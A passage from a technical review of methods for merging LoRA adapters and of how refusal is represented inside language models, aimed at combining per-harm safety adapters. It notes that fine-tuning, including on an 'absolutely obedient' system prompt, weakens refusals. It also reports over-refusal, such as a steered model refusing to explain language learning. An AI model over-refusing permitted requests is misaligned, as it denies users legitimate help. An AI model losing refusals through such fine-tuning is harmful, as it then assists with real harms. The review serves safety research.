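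Trimming usually has little effect on performance. Yadav and colleagues tested adapters for eleven language tasks and found that keeping only the largest 20% of entries worked about as well as keeping them all. But performance fell steadily as they randomly flipped the signs of more of those large entries, while flipping the signs of the bottom 80% had little effect. An adapter that loses the sign vote on many of its large entries has therefore probably lost much of what it learned.

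TIES could discard many of the updates for a rare harm category, though this is an inference that Yadav and colleagues did not test. Trimming compares entries within one adapter, so even an adapter with small updates keeps its top 20%. The sign election compares sizes across adapters, so small updates lose to larger ones. Suppose an adapter for a rare harm trains briefly on a few hundred examples and makes smaller changes than a hate adapter trained on many thousands. TIES would then discard the rare category's updates on most of the entries where the two adapters disagree, however serious the harm. The opposite could also happen, since many passes over a small dataset can produce large updates. A team could check by counting how many of the entries each adapter keeps after trimming then lose the election.

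In their main test of small adapters, Yadav and colleagues used (IA)³ adapters, which rescale a model's internal activations instead of adding BA. The separate adapters averaged 71.4 on the eleven tasks, task arithmetic 63.9 and TIES 66.4. When they took the signs from a jointly trained model instead of electing them, the merged model scored 72.0. Wrong signs therefore explain most of the remaining loss in this experiment. But a team needs everyone's data in one place to train the joint model, and that model scored higher by itself, at 73.1.

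TIES has a mixed record with LoRA adapters. In Zhang and Zhou's tests on eight language tasks, it scored lower than plain addition on RoBERTa-large (an average of 61.3 versus 70.0) but higher on Llama3.2-1B (77.9 versus 65.7). These tests used a fixed λ for each rule, and tuning λ might change the ranking.

### Aligning the adapters first

Voting entry by entry makes sense only if the same entry does a similar job in every adapter. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* gives reason to doubt this for LoRA. When the researchers fed the same images to models trained on different tasks, LoRA updates produced much less similar outputs than full fine-tuning did. Their method, KnOTS, rewrites all the adapters in terms of shared output directions before merging them. It places the full updates side by side in one wide matrix and applies SVD:

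[B₁A₁, B₂A₂, …, BₙAₙ] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ, V₂ᵀ, …, Vₙᵀ]

The columns of U are the shared output directions, and Σ gives their strengths. Vᵢᵀ maps an input to adapter i's amount of each direction. KnOTS applies a rule such as TIES to the V matrices and then multiplies the result by UΣ to get an ordinary weight update.

The alignment has no effect on plain addition, because

UΣV₁ᵀ + UΣV₂ᵀ = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Changing the coordinates removes none of the disturbance. It only helps a rule like TIES make better choices about what to discard.

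On eight image-classification tasks, both plain addition and TIES kept an average of 63.7% of the separate adapters' accuracy, while KnOTS with TIES kept 68.0%. When the researchers merged six Llama3-8B adapters that all judge whether one sentence follows from another, addition kept 90.2%, TIES 90.0% and KnOTS with TIES 92.9%. The similarity of the tasks may have mattered more than the choice of rule, though the two experiments also used different kinds of model.

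*PGSB* (2026) notes that KnOTS aligns only the output side of the adapters, and that the resources it needs grow with the size of the full weight matrices, a dependence LoRA was meant to avoid. Stacking the updates to share input directions instead of output directions gave a worse result on the image tasks, 65.4%. *Compress then Merge* (2026) notes that because KnOTS keeps all the information in the adapters, a developer who wants one small adapter at the end still has to compress the result.

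### Clustering before merging

Another way to reduce conflict is to divide up the training data differently. In *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, Su, Mo and colleagues (2025) convert each training instruction into a vector that represents its meaning, group similar vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and train one adapter per group. They then stack the adapters into a three-dimensional array and approximate it as a sum of simple components, some of which several adapters share. Merging adds up each component's weights across the adapters. If the approximation were exact, this would give the plain sum of the adapters, so any benefit of this step must come from what the approximation leaves out.

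Su and colleagues tested the merged models on ten benchmarks of reasoning, question answering and coding:

| Method | Phi-3 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| One adapter trained on all the data | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| One adapter per task, averaged | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| One adapter per cluster | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| One adapter per cluster, with shared components | 69.1 | 65.0 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the clustering, but part of it may come from merging fewer adapters, since the clustered version merges 10 and the version with one adapter per task merges 256. The benchmarks also test tasks outside the training data, so they measure how well the merged model generalizes, not how much each adapter lost on its own task.

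Clustering has a large drawback for a safety team. Clusters follow the form and topic of the text, so a fraudulent email might end up in the same group as a threatening one, and the team would no longer have a fraud adapter that it could retrain or switch off separately. Clustering also requires pooling the data from all the categories.

### OSRM: choosing what an adapter reads

OSRM acts before training. The fraud adapter disturbs a hateful prompt h₁ by B₂A₂h₁, so Zhang and Zhou look for an A₂ that responds as little as possible to other tasks' inputs. They run k examples from the other task through the base model and collect the vectors that reach the layer as the rows of a matrix H. Then they solve

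minimize ‖AHᵀ‖² subject to AAᵀ = I

The condition requires the rows of A to have length one and be perpendicular to each other. Without it, the best solution would be A = 0, which maps every input to zero.

The solution takes one standard calculation. Form the matrix S = HᵀH/(k − 1) and find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the input space. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the other task's examples vary along it. The best A for a rank-r adapter has as its rows the r eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues:

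A₂ = (vₙ₋ᵣ₊₁, …, vₙ)ᵀ

where n is the number of inputs and the eigenvalues run from largest to smallest. For example, if a layer had three inputs and the eigenvalues were 4, 1 and 0.01, a rank-one fraud adapter would start by reading only the third direction. But the information that identifies fraud might lie in the first. Zhang and Zhou found that freezing A in this position hurt the adapter on its own task, so they use the solution only as a starting point and let training change it. A then moved by up to about 14%.

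The table shows some of the results for RoBERTa-large with eight language tasks. The average covers all eight.

| | Average | Judging grammar | Rating sentence similarity | Classifying sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 88.05 | 68.75 | 91.92 | 96.33 |
| Plain addition | 70.04 | 18.57 | 75.13 | 87.16 |
| TIES | 61.32 | 13.06 | 25.75 | 87.61 |
| Plain addition with OSRM | 76.59 | 32.25 | 77.96 | 91.63 |

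OSRM recovers about a third of the 18 points that plain addition loses, and the separate adapters perform almost as well as they do without it, averaging 87.87. With plain addition, OSRM raised the average by only 1.1 points on Llama3.2-3B but by 9.5 on Llama3-8B.

The main drawback is that each team needs sample features from all the other tasks before training. Zhang and Zhou used 100 examples per task. To protect private data, they suggest sharing only the average of a task's vectors. For a category such as child sexual exploitation, that could be much easier than sharing prompts. But an adapter that outputs zero for the average vector can still respond strongly to individual prompts, because positive and negative responses cancel out in the average.

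OSRM also doesn't work well on finished adapters. When Zhang and Zhou applied it after training, the separate adapters' score fell from 88.05 to 35.07, and the merged model scored 35.26. A team that adds a fraud adapter next year can train it to avoid hateful prompts, but would have to retrain last year's hate adapter to make it avoid fraud prompts.

More samples did not always help. Zhang and Zhou suggest that a larger sample overlaps more with what the adapter needs to learn, so avoiding it discards useful shared knowledge. This loss may matter more for safety than for their eight tasks, because different kinds of harmful prompts seem to have a lot in common.

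### Can developers simply add adapters?

Cao, Truong and Lizarraga argued in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation* (August 2025) that much of this conflict removal may be unnecessary. They reasoned that small random updates in a very large space are likely to be nearly orthogonal, so developers could train adapters separately and add them up. They tested this on GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), using rank-4 adapters for questions about mathematics, medicine and finance. They compared the summed adapters with one adapter trained on the combined data, measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

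| Adapters added | Joint training | Addition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | 482.87 | 438.94 | −9.10% |
| Mathematics and finance | 93.83 | 98.09 | +4.54% |
| Finance and medicine | 205.62 | 262.29 | +27.56% |
| All three | 127.76 | 191.28 | +49.67% |

The updates were close to orthogonal, with typical cosines of 0.05 to 0.07 for the three pairs, but addition was clearly worse than joint training for one pair and much worse when all three adapters were combined. Cao and colleagues noticed that pairs with higher cosines did worse, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend. Addition also had an advantage in this comparison, because the sum of two rank-4 adapters can have rank 8, while the joint adapter has only rank 4. Neither model did well on the mathematics and medicine questions, where perplexity was above 400. The results support addition as a first attempt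 for two adapters, since it takes little compute, but not as a method for a dozen.

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested a merging method that forces adapters to be orthogonal. They trained adapters for 30 visual concepts on SDXL, an image generator, and merged every pair. The method uses random masks to assign each number in a layer's output to only one of the two adapters, which makes their contributions exactly orthogonal. The researchers compared this with plain addition and with random masks that could overlap, making 1,740 images with each method.

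Five people compared pairs of images and chose the one that better showed both concepts. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal method in 81.3% of cases, but most of that gap seems to come from the masks, which lowered image quality. When both methods used masks and differed only in orthogonality, they chose the orthogonal version just 52.7% of the time. Orthogonality brought no clear benefit, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some interference between adapters may even improve images.

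Cao and colleagues measured the angle between weights, while Zhang and colleagues controlled the angle between outputs. Image adapters have to act together on one picture, whereas a hate adapter and a fraud adapter should mostly act on different prompts. Despite these differences, neither experiment gives a safety team much reason to treat orthogonality as a guarantee.

*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* uses a toy example to show how badly adding orthogonal updates can fail. Two networks each multiply a number x by a first weight, replace any negative result with zero, and multiply by a second weight. The first network has weights (1, 1) and gives a positive output only for positive x. The second has weights (−1, 1) and gives a positive output only for negative x. If both weights start at zero, the two updates have a dot product of −1 + 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Adding them gives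 (0, 2), a network that outputs zero for every x. The updates to the first weight are directly opposed, but the dot product is still zero because the updates to the second weight agree by the same amount.

### What an average can hide

Most of these comparisons rank rules by their average score, which can look acceptable even when one task collapses, as judging grammar did under plain addition. In the KnOTS experiments, plain addition and TIES both averaged 63.7%, but TIES kept only 36.8% of the accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 42.1% for addition. On Llama3-8B, OSRM raised the average for plain addition by 9.5 points but lowered the score for spotting duplicate questions from 81.2 to 72.6.

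Suppose a merged safety model kept 95% of the separate adapters' performance on eleven of the twelve MLCommons hazards and 20% on child sexual exploitation. The average would be 88.75%, better than many of the merges described here, but no one would want to release the model. Tuning λ for the best average can make this worse, because the chosen value may score poorly on one category. A team can avoid this by setting a minimum score for each category and considering only values of λ that meet every minimum. If none do, the team can leave the failing category's adapter out of the merge and run it separately.

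## Whether different harms use the same machinery inside the model

A model that refuses to write a racist joke and also refuses to help with a scam may use one internal mechanism for both refusals or a separate one for each. If it uses one, a hate adapter and a fraud adapter will both strengthen it, and adding them together will tend to make the model refuse harmless requests too. If it uses two, each adapter can strengthen its own mechanism, and adding them is less likely to cause this over-refusal. The studies below measured whether refusals share a mechanism in chat models without separate adapters for each harm, so any conclusion about combining such adapters is an inference.

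### One direction for refusal

At each layer, a language model computes a vector for every token of the text, called an activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared the activations for harmful and harmless instructions by subtracting one average from the other:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

The paper found a **refusal direction** in a chat model's activations. Adding this direction to the activations, which researchers call steering, made the model refuse harmless requests. The direction was also necessary for the model to refuse harmful ones. But the paper treated all harmful requests as one class, which left open whether hate and fraud have their own directions.

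### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The later paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a harmfulness direction as well as a refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model classify harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it classifies the request as harmful.

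The angle between the harm direction and the refusal direction depends on where researchers measure them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured it in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The cosine is 0.16 between the harm direction at the user's instruction and the refusal direction at a later point. It is 0.977 when both directions are taken at the instruction, but Reblitz-Richardson calls this result close to tautological because the two sets of prompts used to compute the directions overlap. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine is 0.49.

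How similar the two directions are also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. Chua and colleagues found a similar structure in five model families.

It is less clear how independent harm recognition and refusal are in practice. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), even very large increases along a harm-recognition direction did not increase refusal. But *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the category-specific signals that did most to make a model call a harmless request harmful also tended to cause the most refusals.

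Models also seem to differ in what triggers a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson ran OLMo-3-7B on 42 pairs of closely matched requests and copied part of the model's internal state from one request to the other. Copying more of the directions that represent moral content increased the effect on the model's moral judgments from 5% to 66% of the effect of copying the full state. The effect on refusal leveled off at about 24%, not far from the 33% that a single harm direction produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of test gave 85% for refusal and 79% for moral judgment. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal in OLMo and on broader moral content in Llama, although 42 pairs are too few to measure the gap between refusal and moral judgment in OLMo precisely.

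### How much the categories overlap

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate refusal direction for each of eleven kinds of request. They used 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones for each kind, and took the activations just before the model's answer. They tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for part of the analysis. These are some of the cosines for Gemma, at layer 20:

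| | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Crime | | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Inappropriate topics | | | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Unqualified advice | | | | 0.47 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct directions, but much of the variety comes from requests that aren't harmful, such as incomplete questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for the first four categories in the table are much more alike. Four equal pushes, one along each direction, would add up to 3.7 times the length of a single push, compared with 4 times if the directions were identical and 2 times if they were perpendicular.

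The differences between the categories are still real. When Joad and colleagues recalculated a category's direction from fresh prompts, its cosine with the earlier version was typically at least 0.95. But the choice of dataset also affects the direction. General safety prompts from two datasets gave directions with a cosine of only 0.66, lower than the cosine between hate and crime. Most of the directions also used the same pool of harmless prompts, which may make them look more alike than they are.

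Steering along any of the eleven directions increased both correct and mistaken refusals. In Gemma, at a strength of 60, the hate direction made the model refuse every harmful and harmless test prompt. At a strength of 30, the model refused 98% of harmful prompts with either the hate or the advice direction, but it also refused 65% of harmless prompts with the hate direction and 82% with the advice direction. The directions therefore look interchangeable mainly at high strengths, where the model refuses almost everything. The test deliberately included many harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused before, so the rates of mistaken refusal are higher than a normal user would see.

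The model's wording did change with the direction. Steering along the hate or crime direction tended to produce moral objections, while the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was an AI. To look for common parts, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. For each kind of request, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best separated refused prompts from answered ones. At layer 20, 893 features were on all eleven lists. Lists this long may include many features that barely separate the prompts, which would exaggerate the overlap.

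The cosine of 0.25 in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, also for Gemma-2-9B-IT, suggests more separation than Joad and colleagues found between harms, but only one of its two categories is a harm; the other is questions about the model itself, such as its hidden instructions. The method also affects the figure. The paper calculated the harmful-request direction from the same prompts by subtracting averages and by fitting a classifier, and the two results had a cosine of just 0.68. With ten prompts per category and 3,584 numbers in each activation, many different classifiers would fit perfectly. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) also raises the concern that a measured harm direction may partly reflect how researchers extracted it.

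The steering results in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* are more informative than the angle. With the harmful-request direction added, the model still refused questions about itself more than 80% of the time, but it used words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" about four times as often. When the researchers strengthened internal features associated with harmful requests, the model refused 8 of 50 harmless questions. It declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language is "potentially dangerous". Strengthening features associated with questions about the model caused 7 refusals, and strengthening random features caused none. Features of either type can therefore cause over-refusal, but the style of the refusals differs.

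Refusals unrelated to harm also use part of the same mechanism. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, and they separated mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues describe a process in which the decision to refuse comes first and the reason for refusing is determined later.

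Shah and colleagues' detectors for 55 kinds of harm are nearly identical, which suggests that even recognition of harm is mostly shared across categories. But each detector only had to separate one kind of harm from ordinary prompts, and a general representation of harm is enough for that. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested whether ten kinds of harm could be told apart using only harmful prompts. A linear readout of the activation at the prompt's last token ranked a prompt from the right category above one from outside it between 89% and 97% of the time. The model's activations therefore contain the information an adapter needs to separate hate from fraud, even if most of what the model represents about them is the same.

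### Perpendicular directions can still add up

Even if two harms had perpendicular refusal directions, adapters that write in those directions could together make the model refuse too much. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found up to five mutually perpendicular directions in the same model that all affect refusal. Any combination of them with positive weights also strengthens refusal.

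Park and colleagues show how one layer can hide an overlap that appears in the next. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of eleven harm categories. One pair asks for help with hiding an indoor cannabis farm and with hiding an indoor tomato farm. From each category's harm direction v they removed the part it shares with general harm:

v − (v · g)g

where g is the general harm direction, scaled to length one. The remainder is perpendicular to g and specific to the category. Park and colleagues then added these remainders to the activations for harmless prompts in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

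Some of the remainders, especially those for hate and adult content, still made the model treat the prompts as harmful. Their effect on refusal varied more between models. In Qwen, the hate remainder made the model call harmless requests harmful 60.6 percentage points more often but refuse only 1% of them. The remainder for illegal activity made it call them harmful 5.1 points more often and refuse 7.1% of them.

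Adding a remainder at one layer also usually increased the general harm signal in later layers more than adding a random perpendicular direction did. So if a team trained a hate adapter and a fraud adapter to avoid the general harm direction in one layer, both could still strengthen the general harm signal a few layers later.

The adapters may also be hard to keep separate. Reblitz-Richardson found that, at the token where the model commits to an answer, activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models tested. Two random directions in a 15-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 0.26, compared with about 0.016 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Twelve adapters that must all influence the decision at that token would probably overlap.

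### What this suggests for adapters

Let u be the refusal direction at some layer, scaled to length one. For a prompt with input vector h, adapter i pushes the model towards refusal by

u · (BᵢAᵢh) = qᵢ · h, where qᵢ = AᵢᵀBᵢᵀu

The vector qᵢ describes what the adapter reads when it pushes towards refusal. A hate adapter and a fraud adapter can both write to u even if their q vectors are quite different.

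Given the measurements above, refusal adapters for different harms probably read partly different features from the model's activations but write largely the same change back. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared adapters trained on separate harms. If it is right, adding adapters together is more likely to cause over-refusal than cancellation. The fraud adapter could cancel the hate adapter's effect only if its q · h were negative on hateful prompts, and training on refusals does little to make it negative. Over-refusal only requires several small positive pushes to add up on the same harmless prompt, as in the earlier two-adapter example.

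How much an adapter affects other harm categories probably depends on what it learns. A fraud adapter might make the model recognize more fraud, which should mostly affect prompts that resemble fraud. Or it might make the model more likely to refuse in general, which would affect every category. An adapter can easily learn this general tendency if its training data pair every harmful question with the same "I'm sorry, but I can't help".

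The earlier finding was that adapters for the same task develop similar B matrices, while those for different tasks do not. Whether this supports or counts against a shared output depends on whether refusing hate and refusing fraud count as the same task.

Son and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, by training models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer, one after the other. When models learned the safety refusals first, they lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The opposite order largely avoided this. The result doesn't carry over directly to adding separately trained adapters together, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

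Adapters can also change the geometry. Chua and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter to bring the harm and refusal directions closer together in layers 25 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions became more alike in those layers and stayed more alike in later layers. Measurements on the base model may therefore not hold once several adapters are merged into it.

A team could test the inference by adding its refusal adapters at full strength and counting two kinds of prompt:

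- harmless prompts that the merged model refuses although no adapter refused them alone
- harmful prompts that the merged model answers although their own category's adapter refused them alone

If the second kind were common and the first rare, the inference would be wrong. The adapters need to be at full strength because averaging weakens each one, which could cause missed refusals that look like cancellation. Finding that the adapters' average changes to the activations point in unrelated directions and affect refusal separately would also count against the inference.

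Adapters that rewrite harmful text may behave quite differently from refusal adapters. Refusing is nearly the same act for every harm, but removing a slur and toning down a violent scene require different words. Two rewriting adapters are therefore less likely to write in the same direction, and adding them seems more likely to garble or weaken the edits than to produce too much of one behavior. They may also be more sensitive to small disturbances. A shift in vocabulary like the one in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* leaves a refusal intact but could spoil a rewrite, which depends on exact wording. Merging a rewriting adapter with a refusal adapter could also make the model refuse to produce the corrected text.

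## What has been measured when safety adapters are merged

A team that has trained six refusal adapters, each for one harm category, can check whether they still work after a merge by making a table with a row for each set of adapters. The first six columns give the failure rate in each category, meaning the share of its harmful prompts that the model answers. The seventh gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

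| Adapters in use | Rows | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1 | How often the model fails without help |
| Each adapter alone | 6 | What each adapter does in its own category and in the other five |
| Each pair | 15 | Which partner makes an adapter worse |
| All six | 1 | How the finished system performs |
| One adapter trained on all six categories | 1 | Whether separate training cost anything |

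Six adapters can form 64 sets, counting the empty one. The table uses 23 of them, plus the jointly trained adapter. It leaves out the 41 sets of three, four or five adapters.

Let f(S) be the failure rate on hateful prompts when the adapters in S are active. The interference from the fraud adapter is then

f(hate, fraud) − f(hate)

and its off-target effect on hateful prompts is f(fraud) − f(none).

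The team can also use the pair results to predict how the full merge will behave. Suppose the hate adapter alone lets through 5% of hateful prompts, and each of its five possible partners raises this to 6%. If the effects simply add up, the full merge will let through 10%. If it lets through 25%, three or more adapters are interacting in a way the pair tests missed, and the team has to test some of the remaining 41 sets. The six sets that leave out a single adapter are a good place to start because they show which one to remove.

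If the merge multiplies every adapter by 0.3, the team should also test each adapter alone at 0.3, or it will mistake the effect of scaling for interference from the other adapters. The harmless prompts need to be hard to distinguish from harmful ones in each category, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score in all six harm categories.

### How many prompts the table needs

Suppose the team wants to notice if failures in a category rise from 5% to 8%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts per category, for each row of the table:

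n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Six categories then need 6,330 prompts, and running them through 23 sets of adapters produces 145,590 responses. A small model can generate those responses with little compute, but writing 6,330 distinct harmful prompts is much more work.

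The formula assumes a fresh sample of prompts for each row. A team would more likely run the same prompts every time and count how many outcomes change, which can require far fewer prompts. If the merge breaks 3% of the prompts and fixes none, about 260 are enough. If the failures before and after the merge are unrelated, the team needs more than 1,000. Checking six categories at once also raises the chance of a false alarm in at least one of them. Dividing the 5% limit by six to correct for this increases the original figure to about 1,630.

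Common test sets are much smaller. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that HEx-PHI, which several of the studies below use, has 30 harmful instructions in each of 11 categories. With 30 prompts, the failure rate would have to rise from 5% to roughly 31% for a team to have an 80% chance of noticing. A category with no failures in 30 prompts could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%. AdvBench, another common set, has 520 instructions in total, about half of what a single category needs.

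### One task adapter and one safety adapter

Most experiments on merging for safety combine one task adapter with one general safety adapter. Training a chat model on a new task often weakens its refusals, even if the data are harmless, and the merge is meant to restore those refusals. These experiments can show whether a safety adapter still works after a merge, but not whether adapters for different harm categories, such as hate and fraud, interfere with each other.

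Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, worked with Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained the task adapter on 30 instructions whose system prompt told the model to be absolutely obedient, which is known to undermine refusals. The safety adapter learned from 10 to 30 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The fused weights were

W = W₀ + (1 − λ)BₜAₜ + λBₛAₛ

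where t stands for task and s for safety. GPT-4 rated the responses to HEx-PHI prompts from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

| Safety weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.16 | 3.12 | 2.97 | 2.64 | 1.14 |
| Harmfulness rate | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

About three quarters of the improvement comes as λ rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The model's tendency to refuse may rise smoothly with λ but change its answers only after passing a threshold, which would explain the jump. A team that tested only 0.1 and 0.2 would have concluded that fusion hardly works.

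However, raising λ also turns down the task adapter, which caused the harm in the first place. The experiment by Farn and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. They trained LoRA adapters for ordinary tasks and then averaged the fine-tuned model with the original one. In their simplest method, the merged weights are

(1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + λBA

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an adapter trained on patient-doctor conversations raised the rate of harmful responses on HEx-PHI from 1.22% to 38.85%. Averaging the adapted model's weights with the original model's, which is equivalent to applying the task adapter at reduced strength with no safety adapter, lowered the rate to 4.06%. The score on the medical task rose slightly, from 0.571 to 0.574.

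So the fall to 2.0% in the fusion study could come from the safety adapter, the weaker task adapter, or both. Running the task adapter alone at a weight of 0.6 would help separate these effects, but the results table doesn't include that run.

Another problem is that some of the 44.2% may be misgraded refusals. The task adapter taught the model to open its answers with a promise to obey, and Gudipudi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 rated such answers as harmful even when a refusal followed.

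They also tested 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, and found exaggerated refusals at λ = 0.4. They had also trained their task adapter on prompts from XSTest, so this may not be an independent test. They describe 0.3 as the more balanced setting, though at that weight nearly a third of the responses to harmful prompts still got the worst rating.

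Training a single adapter on the task data mixed with 3% of the safety examples, as an alternative to fusion, also worked, but the result depended on which prompts were picked. This sensitivity is expected, since 3% of 30 examples is about one prompt.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, mix in the safety adapter only where the task adapter seems to have done damage. For each matrix that the adapter modifies, they compute V, the difference between the weights of the chat model and those of the base model it was made from. V stands for what safety training changed, though it includes everything else that chat training changed as well. They then compare the task update ΔW with its projection CΔW, where

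C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and ‖V‖ is the overall magnitude of V. If the cosine between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they replace the task update with a weighted average of the task and safety updates. Otherwise they leave it alone. In the main experiments this changed 28 of 64 matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the two Qwen models.

The next table shows the percentage of unsafe responses on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, when the task was school mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues trained safety adapters on four amounts of data, and the table gives the lowest percentage among them.

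| Model | No adapter | Task adapter | Safety adapter | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 27.8 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 25.3 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 |

The SafeMERGE evaluation comes closer to the interaction table because it includes the base model, each adapter alone and the pair. Merging undid most of the damage from the task adapter, and mathematics accuracy either rose or fell by less than half a point. But the merged model was always less safe than the model with only the safety adapter, and on Llama-2 it was less safe than the original chat model. This loss isn't necessarily interference, since the safety adapter has a weight of only about 0.2 or 0.3 in the merged matrices and is absent from the others.

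Merging also did at least as well as joint training here. When Djuhera and colleagues added 2,500 safety examples to the mathematics data, the unsafe rates were 7.5%, 12.5%, 13.7% and 12.5%, in the order of the table. SafeMERGE may have had an advantage, because its threshold and weights came from experiments on the same mathematics and DirectHarm tests. But it also did better than joint training for all four models on HEx-PHI, a more independent check.

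The merging rule also affected the results. Dropping entries at random before merging gave about the same results as plain weighted averaging. TIES, which sets the sign of each entry by vote, was safer than averaging on Llama-2, but on the other three models it was less safe and lost most or all of the gain in mathematics. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), which also merges a user's adapter with a safety adapter, compared its own method with three standard rules. Some of the standard rules gave slightly lower harm scores than its method, but clearly lower accuracy on the user's task.

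Both methods rely on a difference between the two adapters that doesn't exist between adapters for different harm categories. *Jailbreak to Protect* removes the parts of the safety adapter that interfere with the user's adapter, so the user's adapter has priority. A team merging hate and fraud adapters has no obvious reason to give either one priority. SafeMERGE checks for updates that point away from safety in general. Hate and fraud adapters would probably both pass that test, even if they interfered badly with each other.

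### Results for separate categories

Overall harm scores don't show which categories a merge protects. Farn and colleagues reported HEx-PHI results by category for two models and two tasks. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses in only three of the 11 categories: malware, political campaigning and privacy violations. After fine-tuning on reasoning problems or medical conversations, harmful responses increased in every category, with the largest increases in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with harmful responses in more categories and also ended up with many on fraud and political campaigning.

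Merging with the original model reduced harmful responses in most categories, but some didn't improve. No merging method was best everywhere. Plain averaging did best on Llama-3 but not on Qwen2.5.

These results make it plausible that the same merge can help some categories much more than others, but they are weak evidence about any particular category because each has only 30 prompts. Farn and colleagues trained every adapter three times with different random seeds, which reduces training noise but doesn't add any prompts. Their safety classifier also made mistakes, and they warn that it may struggle with subtle requests.

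The differences between merging methods are also hard to interpret. For the medical adapter on Llama-3, the harmful rate on HEx-PHI was 4.06% with plain averaging, 23.41% with a method that drops entries at random, and 24.26% with one that interpolates along a curve instead of a straight line. But Farn and colleagues chose the merging weight λ separately for each method, based on performance on the medical task, so the two worse methods may have had higher harmful rates only because they kept more of the medical adapter.

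Gudipudi and colleagues also plotted average ratings for the 11 HEx-PHI categories. The task adapter alone produced harmful answers in nearly all of them, and fusion lowered the ratings in every category. At λ = 0.4, only six or seven of the 330 prompts still led to answers with the worst rating, too few to tell which categories remain weak.

Both studies measure how evenly one general source of safety, either a safety adapter or the original model, protects against different harms. Neither includes an adapter for a single harm category, so neither can detect interference between categories. The unevenness is still relevant to a team with six adapters, because if refusals of fraud are more fragile than refusals of hate, the same disturbance will do more damage to the fraud adapter.

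### Merging compared with training on everything

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison of merging and joint training. To produce models that were helpful, honest and harmless, they sorted ten datasets into five groups by which of these qualities the data promote, trained one model per group, and merged the five. They compared the result with single models trained on mixtures of all the data. They trained whole networks, not LoRA adapters, so their numbers may not carry over to adapters.

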